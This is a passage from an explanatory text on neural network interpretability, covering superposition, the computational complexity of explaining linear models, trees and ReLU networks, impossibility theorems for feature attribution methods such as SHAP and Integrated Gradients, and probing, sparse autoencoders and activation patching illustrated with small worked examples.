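The scheme works for the first four kinds of text, but for code with French comments it misses the French entirely and registers the code at half strength. If such texts are rare, the network loses little and gains a feature. Interference like this can be much milder in a large network, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions can far exceed the number of dimensions.

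The best evidence for superposition in language models comes from methods that search a layer's activations for directions instead of examining one unit at a time. Barez and colleagues report that these methods have recovered millions of features from shared activation spaces. Many of these features are easier to label than individual units, and changing some of them alters the model's behaviour in the expected way.

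The survey nevertheless treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and I think the examples above make it clear why.

The French and legal features made two units polysemantic without superposition, since there were only two features to store. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that trained networks can also have polysemantic units without superposition. They also note that the search methods can find readable features where there is no superposition, and that many of the features found may be illusory or play no part in what the model does.

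Not every feature is a direction. The survey lists cases in which networks encode information in curved shapes or across several interacting groups of dimensions. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also encode refusal in other ways. Methods for extracting features and circuits have to account for these possibilities.

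### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

Lipton complained that people call linear models interpretable without saying what they mean. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the claim one exact meaning. They choose a question about a model's output and work out how the time needed to answer it grows with the model's size. For that question, one kind of model is more interpretable than another if answering it for the first kind is in an easier class of problems. All inputs and outputs in the paper are yes or no, so a linear model is a weighted sum with a threshold.

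An invented scorecard shows why linear models do well. The lender approves anyone with at least 4 points, and this applicant has 10.

| Fact | Points if true | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Has a steady job | 5 | Yes |
| Has savings | 3 | Yes |
| Owns a home | 2 | Yes |
| Missed a payment last year | −4 | No |

Each fact contributes its points regardless of the others, so we can find the smallest number of changes that would make the lender refuse by starting with those that remove the most points. Losing the job removes 5 points, a missed payment 4, losing the savings 3 and losing the home 2. Losing the job leaves 5 points and a missed payment then leaves 1, so two facts would have to change.

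The same ranking gives the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval. If the job and the clean payment record stay fixed, the applicant has at least 5 points whatever happens to the savings and the home. No single fact guarantees approval. A computer can find this set for thousands of inputs almost instantly, because most of the work is sorting.

No such ranking exists for the two-unit network. At (1, 1), changing either input alone moves the output from 0 to 1, but changing both leaves it at 0. The effect of one change depends on the others, so in a larger network a computer may have to search through combinations of changes.

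Barceló and colleagues prove that the search can be hard by showing that ReLU networks can compute any logical formula. The unit h₂ is a logical "and", since it is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and max(0, 1 − x) is a logical "not". Every other formula can be built from these two.

Suppose a town wants to post guards at crossroads so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. We can build a network with one input for each crossroads and an output of 1 if every street is guarded. With no guards, the output is 0. The smallest change to the inputs that flips the output is then the smallest set of guards that covers every street. Computer scientists call this the vertex cover problem, and nobody knows a fast method that always solves it. A fast method for finding the smallest change that flips the output of any network would also solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

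The results use standard classes of problems. A computer solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. For the town, the evidence is a list of guarded crossroads that is short enough and covers every street. coNP is defined the same way, but for evidence of a "no". A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

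Two of the classes are probably harder still. Σ₂ᵖ covers problems with one search inside another, such as whether some small set of inputs fixes the output for all values of the remaining inputs. #P covers counting solutions rather than finding one.

| Question about one case | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes flip the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
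| Do these inputs fix the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some k inputs or fewer fix the output? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

The first three questions are easier to answer for linear models than for networks, provided that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution. The fourth is in the same complexity class for both, but Barceló and colleagues find that for linear models a computer can efficiently approximate the count, or compute it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, it can do neither efficiently for networks.

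Decision trees reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests. One question is easier to answer for them than for linear models and another is harder, so it is difficult to rank models on a single scale of interpretability. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) concludes that even models designed to be interpretable can take exponential time to explain.

The table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues find a difference by using a finer theory that treats the number of allowed changes separately from the size of the network. For networks whose weights have few digits, they prove that finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6. The proof relies on the further assumption that a certain series of complexity classes keeps getting larger, and the result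 doesn't show whether adding a seventh layer makes the problem harder.

These results measure how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. Even a linear model too large for anyone to picture does very well by that standard. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, but it captures something that matters to a refused applicant, who usually wants to know what would have to change.

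### When linear models are hard too

The questions in the table concern one case at a time. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study similar questions about all possible cases at once, and linear models lose much of their advantage on these. Checking whether a given set of inputs determines the output for every applicant is coNP-complete even for a linear model with a threshold.

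The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Another scorecard shows the connection. Five facts are worth 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 points, a sixth is worth 1 point, and the lender approves anyone with at least 100. The sixth fact can change the decision only for someone whose other points total exactly 99. No combination of the five numbers adds up to 99, so the sixth fact never matters, even though its coefficient is not zero. If the lender raises the threshold to 102, the sixth fact matters for applicants with 23 + 31 + 47 = 101 points from the other five.

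With five facts there are only 32 combinations to check. With a hundred there are about 10³⁰, and no known method avoids a very long search in every case. (For small whole numbers like these there is a quick method. The hard cases have weights with many digits.)

The sixth coefficient still describes the score exactly. The difficulty comes from the threshold, which turns the score into a decision. Most people who ask about a lender's model care about the decision.

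The same global check is also coNP-complete for networks, so the gap between the two kinds of model disappears on this question, but it remains on others. For example, checking whether changing one particular input would flip the output in every case takes polynomial time for a linear model but is coNP-complete for networks.

It is easier to find the smallest set of inputs that determines a network's output in every case than to find the smallest set for a single case. A single case can have an enormous number of minimal sets, meaning sets from which no input can be dropped, but Bassan and colleagues prove that the function as a whole has only one. A computer can find it by going through the inputs in any order and dropping each one that never affects the output. Each check is hard, but existing programs for verifying networks can attempt it, and the method needs only one check per input.

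A set of inputs that guarantees the output may not be very informative, because it must include any input that matters in even one strange case. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore require only that the inputs keep the output the same with at least a chosen probability, averaged over a fixed dataset. A computer can find a minimal set of this kind in polynomial time for any model whose outputs it can compute efficiently, including a deep network. The corresponding problem for a single case remains NP-hard.

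Fixing one more fact about an applicant can lower the probability that a model makes the same decision. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job or savings, and a dataset contains one applicant for each of the four combinations. Three of the four are approved, including the one with a job but no savings. Only one of the two applicants without savings is approved, so fixing the lack of savings lowers the probability of approval from 75% to 50%. But if each applicant's savings status is fixed in turn, the probability of getting that applicant's decision rises on average from 62.5% to 75%. This average never falls when another input is fixed, so a computer can discard inputs one by one without missing a smaller set that would also work among those it keeps. However, the result describes the dataset as a whole, and a refused applicant may be very different from the average.

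### What the October 2026 refutation changed

Completeness results describe the worst case. They imply that, if P differs from NP, no method answers the question quickly for every network, though a particular network may be easy, as the two-unit example is. Whether P differs from NP is still open, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) confirms.

Claims about exact running times often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition offers up to three alternatives. There are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

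In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n and which also counts the solutions. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's version grows like n × log log n / √(log n). For large enough n, this is less than any fixed fraction of n, but the running time is still far from polynomial.

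The results in the table for linear models, trees and networks still hold. Their proofs translate one problem into another without using the hypothesis, and the gaps between linear models and networks require only that P differs from NP. The worst-case time for listing a network's regions is also unaffected, because it describes only how long one method can take.

Any claim that a question about networks must take 2ᶜⁿ steps because of the hypothesis now needs another argument, though it could still be true. The new algorithm does not provide fast answers either. Computational Complexity points out that it gives nothing new for subset sum, the problem behind the hard questions about linear models, because translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a question about a network generally adds variables for its internal units as well, so trying all the inputs may still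 be faster.

Theorists have already begun to adapt to the new 3-SAT method. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) shows that a substantially faster solution to a different problem about logical formulas would yield an even faster method for 3-SAT. Running-time claims about networks could be rebuilt in the same way, with a weaker bound.

The refutation makes no practical difference to someone querying a real model. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large.

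## Scoring the inputs: what feature attribution can establish

Feature attribution methods score how much each input contributed to one output. A lender might use one to tell a borrower how much income and missed payments each contributed to a prediction. There is an obvious way to compute these scores for a linear model, but there are many ways to do it for a deep network, and they often give different scores.

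### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient:

gradientⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ

In the two-unit network that compares an applicant's form with the bank statements, it is −1 for each input when both documents show a second job.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a linear regression to the results, usually giving more weight to copies close to the original. The regression coefficients are the inputs' scores. If the alterations are tiny, these scores roughly match the gradient. If the alterations instead switch each input fully on or off, and all copies count equally, LIME repeats the last section's regression on the two-unit network and gives both inputs a score of zero.

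Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare the case x with a baseline x′, such as an average applicant or a black image. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that each input has moved:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case.

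SHAP uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a team's winnings among its players. Start at the baseline and switch the inputs one by one to their values in the case. How much each switch changes the output may depend on which inputs have already been switched, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and j) − f(S)]

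The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the case's values and the rest have the baseline's, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so software usually samples them. The most common version of SHAP, described in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), repeats this calculation for many baselines from the training data and averages the results.

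In a linear model the gradient is wⱼ everywhere, and switching an input changes the output by the same amount in any order. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a fixed baseline therefore both give

score = wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

which is the coefficient times the distance from the baseline. The lender's formula for late payment was 20 − 0.4 × income + 5 × missed payments, so it predicts 23 days for a borrower with an income of 30 and three missed payments. Against a baseline borrower with an income of 40 and no missed payments, for whom it predicts 4 days, income scores +4 and missed payments +15. Against a borrower with an income of 20 and one missed payment, the scores are −4 and +10.

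Whether this income counts for or against the borrower depends on what it is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method involves such choices, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

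### Zero for both inputs

The two-unit network outputs 1 if exactly one document shows a second job. Suppose both do, so the case is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Order | Change made by x₁ | Change made by x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | +1 | −1 |
| x₂ first | −1 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same result. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises to the ridge and then falls, so the gradient is +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, and the average is zero.

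Both inputs score zero, although changing either one flips the output from 0 to 1.

The zero scores are correct because the network gives the same output for the case and the baseline, which leaves no difference to divide up, and the two inputs play identical roles. But a score of zero doesn't mean that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that mistakenly treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

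A different baseline would help. With a baseline of (0, 1), the form scores −1 and the statements score 0. If SHAP averages over all four combinations, each input scores −0.25, which at least has the right sign. But someone who doesn't already know how the network behaves can't tell which baseline will be informative.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the difficulty extends to every method with two properties that people often cite as advantages of SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

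A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions, one per input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth models.

In an additive model, the score of any input is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline, where fⱼ is that input's own function. The score depends on the function's values at the case and over the baseline, but not on its slope at the case. An applicant who is thinking of asking for a raise needs to know that slope.

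Two invented models of creditworthiness show the consequence. The applicant earns €30,000, the baseline income is €20,000, and each model's output changes linearly between the incomes shown.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| €28,000 | 48 | 52 |
| €30,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| €32,000 | 52 | 48 |

Every complete method gives income a score of +10 in both models, even though a raise of €2,000 would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

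The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs. For any behaviour near the case the user is asking about, the class must include models that behave that way there and continue in linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this because they are piecewise linear, but a linear model can't because its slope is the same everywhere. If income scores +10 at a distance of €10,000 from the baseline, a linear model's slope must be exactly one point per €1,000. The baseline must also include a point outside the range of changes the user is asking about, such as €20,000 in this example.

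Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a hypothesis test. The applicant sees only the attribution scores and has to decide whether more income would raise or lower the output. Any rule for deciding is allowed, including tossing a coin. They measure the rule's specificity, which is its probability of being right about the rising model on which it does worst, and its sensitivity, the same probability for falling models. Always answering "raise" gives 1 and 0, and a coin gives ½ and ½. The theorem is that

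specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every rule that relies on a complete and linear method. No such rule can do better than guessing.

Models A and B have the same score, so any rule based on the score must treat them alike. If the rule answers "raise" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. Its accuracy in the worst cases can't be higher than these probabilities. The full proof generalizes this example by showing that, for any score and any two behaviours near the case, there is a model with each behaviour that receives that score.

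The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible networks, and it doesn't rule out that training might favour models whose scores do reflect their slopes. But a user who trusts the scores is relying on some such fact about training or data, and needs evidence for it. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that scores and slopes can often disagree in very simple models. One example is the family of curves ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a baseline whose values average zero and whose squares average between ½ and 1. At x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the curves.

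The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient always gives the right answer for a small enough change to the input, but we can't determine from the gradient alone how small that change must be.

### Eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to see what happens with ordinary training. Five datasets were tabular (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three contained images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10's photographs of objects). Average test accuracy on the seven classification datasets ranged from 80% to 100%.

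They scored the inputs of 20 test cases per dataset, then checked the scores against the networks' behaviour by moving one input at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction. One task was to predict whether raising the input would increase the output more than lowering it. The other was to identify the inputs to which the output was unusually sensitive, meaning it varied more than for 80% of the inputs in a comparison sample.

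SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, whichever of 40 cut-offs the researchers applied to the scores. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables but not on others. No method clearly beat guessing on images.

The experiments on tabular data seem to me more telling than those on images, because they test the kind of question people ask, such as whether a higher income helps in a credit model. Each question in the image experiments concerned a slight change to a single pixel, which few people want to know about a photograph.

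### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then running the model to answer it. Running models A and B once each with an input of €32,000 is enough to tell them apart. Running the two-unit network on all four combinations of 0 and 1 describes its behavior completely for those inputs.

For larger questions, a simple procedure is to change the inputs at random within the range of interest, run the model each time, and report an effect if the output ever moves. This never gives a false alarm. If there is a limit to how steeply the output can change, the procedure will also find any sizeable effect given enough runs, because inputs close to one that moves the output a lot must also move it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the limit on steepness is 1. About 20,000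 runs would detect such an effect with over 90% probability.

That takes little compute for most models. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the procedure is practical for testing a specific suspicion about a few inputs but not for an open-ended search through a whole image.

### Credit for suppressors

The theorem is about the function a model computes. Other papers use suppressor variables to test whether a high score shows that an input is related to the target.

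*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how popular methods treat a suppressor variable. Its results are easy to reproduce with the two sensors from the section on linear regression, where x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and the model is x₁ − x₂. Suppose x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

| Method | First sensor | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
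| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Smallest change that brings the output to 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Permutation importance: growth in squared error after shuffling the input | 4 | 2 |
| Average output among cases with the same reading | 1 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

LIME resembles the gradient here because the model is linear. The methods in the last two rows ignore the suppressor because they use the statistics of the data as well as the model. So does FIRM (the feature importance ranking measure), which computes how much the average output varies with an input's value.

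An attribution method that uses the data can still give the suppressor a nonzero score. One version of SHAP replaces missing inputs with values that are typical given the known ones. It gives the suppressor a score of 0 in this case, but 0.5 when the sensors read 0 and −1.

Like the model's coefficients, the first four rows describe the function correctly but mislead someone trying to locate the brain signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that most practical uses of attribution depend on knowing which inputs are related to the target, and gives the example of a hiring model in which a protected attribute such as sex gets a high score. An auditor would want to know whether the model is exploiting a link between sex and job performance or subtracting the influence of sex from another input, but the score is compatible with both.

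The usual checks don't catch this either. Many researchers test an attribution by removing the high-scoring inputs and seeing whether the model's accuracy falls. Removing a suppressor does lower accuracy, so methods that give suppressors high scores pass the test.

In 2025 Gjølbye and colleagues proposed PatternLocal, which extends the activation pattern to non-linear models, to reduce such false credit. In their simplest example, the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁ × s₂. A good model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the disturbance d. At the point (2, 1, 0) its gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ scores as much as x₁. PatternLocal replaces each score with the covariance between that input and the local linear approximation, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. For x₃, the three terms contribute 1, −2 and 1 times the variance of d, so its score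 is zero.

That cancellation depends on correlations across the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood, the points spread almost evenly in all directions, so the correlations fade and x₃ regains its score. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the inputs vary together but narrow enough for a linear approximation to hold.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which they knew which pixels carried the information. It beat the other attribution methods in most settings. But it did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the model at all, when shapes could appear anywhere and in any of four orientations against correlated noise. On brain scans with artificial lesions, the edge detectors failed and PatternLocal matched the lesions better. However, the researchers tuned every method against the known right answers,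 which users of real data don't have. The method also needs plenty of training data near each case, and images that line up with one another, as medical scans usually do.

### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

For images, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map, in which pixels with larger scores stand out. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network.

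"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the attribution maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave essentially the same map for the randomized network as for the trained one. Integrated Gradients was in between. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the originals, but the outline of the bird in the input image was still visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline.

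In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. The maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the structure of the input clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them as explanations.

These tests were widely influential, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still checks its maps by randomising weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed too when the pictures were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, there is little else for a map to highlight, even when the network's weights are randomised.

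Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a more demanding experiment that controlled what the networks learned. They trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats; in a second, it appeared on half of each; and in a third, on none. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

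Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area. Whether the watermark had been a clue to the animal during training explained at most 3%.

This undermines a well-known success story, in which earlier researchers used an attribution method to conclude that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. They may well have been right, but the map would probably have highlighted the watermark whether or not the classifier relied on it.

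The experiment has two limits. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, which were what changed in the 2018 tests. A watermark can also affect a network that never saw one in training. The third group's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the set where half the images of each animal had a watermark, so some of the highlighting may correctly describe how those networks responded.

### What the scores can still do

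When a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that people add to a finished model, matches the model's reasoning, the match is not always a matter of chance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) rejects some critics' claim that it always is. A gradient is exactly the output's rate of change at one point. Shapley values exactly divide the difference between two outputs among the inputs by a stated rule, so they can soundly explain how a prediction of 23 days came to differ from one of 4.

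If a model's function ignores an input completely, Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP always give that input a score of zero. A non-zero score, computed exactly, therefore proves that the model uses the input somewhere. If a lender claims that its model ignores age, such a score for age refutes the claim, but a score of zero would not confirm it, as the two-unit network shows.

The inference fails for the version of SHAP that fills in typical values. Suppose the lender's two income figures, from the form and the payslips, always agree, but the model reads only the form. If income accounts for a difference of 4 days, the common version of SHAP gives 4 to the form and 0 to the payslips, while the version that fills in typical values gives 2 to each. Janzing and colleagues regard the second answer as a mistake. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues instead that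 the choice between versions depends on the purpose. A borrower who wants to change the prediction needs the first answer, while a researcher looking for anything associated with late payment may prefer the second.

That reply removes some of the disagreement between methods, but rankings can still be unstable when inputs contain overlapping information. If the lender retrains the model, the new version may rely on the payslips instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once. In its tests, the order of two equally important inputs flipped about half the time, and switching to the other version of SHAP did not help.

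What counts as an error also depends on the purpose of the attribution. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) builds a forecasting model with an extra term that is zero whenever two inputs keep their usual relation. One of these inputs affects the output only through that term, so it has no effect on realistic data. All eight methods compared gave that input a non-zero score, which the paper counts as a failure. If a lending model had a similar term, the same kind of score could be a useful warning to an auditor, because an applicant whose form and payslips disagree would trigger the term.

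*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise separates understanding a model from understanding a phenomenon, and defends post-hoc methods as part of scientific practice. This defence is reasonable if scientists treat a high score as a hypothesis and test it by running the model again or collecting new data.

Attribution scores can also be useful without individually explaining anything. A lender learns only months later whether its new borrowers default, so it can't immediately check its model's accuracy on them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring the attribution scores instead. If their distribution among new applicants differs from that among earlier ones, the model is responding to a different mix of inputs, and the lender has a reason to investigate before it has data on defaults.

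## Tracing effects by intervening inside a network

Feature attribution treats a network as a single step from inputs to output. Researchers who have the weights can also study the steps in between. Networks are unusually well suited to causal study because these researchers can record every activation during a run, set any of them to a chosen value, and let the rest of the computation continue from there. They can also rerun the same input as often as they like, changing one thing each time, which a lender cannot do with a borrower.

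Deciding what to change is the hard part, because a language model has an enormous number of activations and many of its units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for patterns in the activations before they change anything.

### Reading activations without changing them

A probe is a small model, often a linear or logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a layer's activations. If it does well on new cases, the layer contains information about that property in a form the probe can use. Barez and colleagues describe many studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether probes could recover properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

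In the two-unit network that compares a form with bank statements, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give (h₁, h₂) the values (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). A probe for whether both documents show a second job needs only h₂. A probe for whether the form shows one can be right on at most three of the four inputs, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden values. Here the probe's failure shows that the hidden units no longer distinguish the two documents.

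A probe's success is harder to interpret, because a probe can find a concept in the activations even if the model's computation doesn't depend on it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's common gaps between evidence and claim. Suppose we add a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁), and give it a weight of 0 in the output. A probe on h₃ would identify every form that mentions a second job, but the output would be the same whatever value h₃ took.

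Probes also require someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where a is the list of activations, â is the reconstruction, the f's are the feature values and λ is the price of using them. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or get a language model to write a label and check whether the label predicts when the feature is active.

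Nothing in this formula refers to human concepts. In an earlier example, legal text added (1, 1) to two units and French text added (1, −1), so French legal text gave (2, 0). An autoencoder can rebuild (2, 0) from a legal feature and a French feature, or from a single feature for French legal text. If every feature's direction has length 1, the pair adds 2.83λ to the total, while the single feature adds 2λ. With enough French legal texts in the data, training may well produce the single, narrower feature instead of the pair.

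In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. They wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

A sensible label can also be a poor guide to what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active when a Claude model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other didn't change the answer. The second feature mattered for colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

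Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify that feature. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the example texts. It improved to 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. The test was small, but it suggests that changing a feature is still the reliable way to find out what it does.

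### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation replaces an activation with a value meant to be uninformative. If we set h₂ to 0 in the two-unit network, the outputs for the four inputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0. So h₂ affects the output only when both documents show a second job.

The size of the effect depends on what replaces the activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, distinguishes replacing an activation with zero, its average, random values, or its value on another input. At (1, 1), replacing h₂ with zero gives an output of 2, while replacing it with its average over the four inputs, ¼, gives 1.5. The review favours values from other inputs because they disturb the network's usual activations less.

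Activation patching replaces an activation inside the network with the one computed on a specific other input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the researcher has to choose a clean input, a corrupted input, a place in the network and a number that measures the behaviour. The researcher copies the activation at that place from the clean run into the corrupted run and checks whether the clean behaviour returns. This is most informative when the two inputs differ in one controlled way.

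Let the clean input be (1, 0), where the documents disagree and the output is 1. The corrupted input is (1, 1), where they agree and the output is 0.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output (y = h₁ − 2h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with h₂ from the clean run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted, with h₁ from the clean run | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Corrupted, with both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

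Moving both activations restores the clean output because the output depends on nothing else. Moving h₂ alone changes the output by +2, which overshoots, and moving h₁ alone changes it by −1, which is the wrong direction. These effects add up to the joint effect of +1 only because the last step is a weighted sum. With more non-linear layers after the patch, they might not add up.

The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. Suppose the researcher records only whether the network flags the application, which it does when y is at least ½. Patching h₂ then appears to succeed completely, while patching h₁ appears to do nothing, even though patching h₁ moved the output by a full point.

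### Internal states that no input produces

None of the four inputs produces the hidden states (2, 0) or (1, 1). Fractional inputs can't either, because h₁ is 2 only when the inputs total 2, and then h₂ is 1. Both single patches therefore measure how the output step responds to combinations it never receives in normal use.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching generally risks putting a network into a state it would not reach naturally. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They prove that enough patches of this kind will produce an unnatural state unless the natural states form a box whose sides line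 up with the units' axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on real networks, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

An unnatural state may be harmless. Adding 2 to h₁ and 1 to h₂ leaves y unchanged, so the impossible state (3, 1) gives the same output as (1, 0). But suppose the lender's network had one more unit, max(0, y − 1), that referred applications to a fraud team. No applicant could activate it, because y never exceeds 1, but patching h₂ raises y to 2 and switches the unit on. An analyst would conclude that h₂ helps control referrals, even though the network never refers any applicant. Grant and colleagues construct similar cases, in which a patch appears to confirm a hypothesis by activating a hidden pathway.

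Software can at least warn us when a patched activation is unusual. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far a patched activation is from its usual range, accounting for correlations, and flags distances above 2. If we apply the same formula to h₁ and h₂ together, the natural states have distances of at most 1.7, while (2, 0) and (1, 1) have distances of 3.3 and 3. Checking each unit separately would miss both, because each value is normal by itself.

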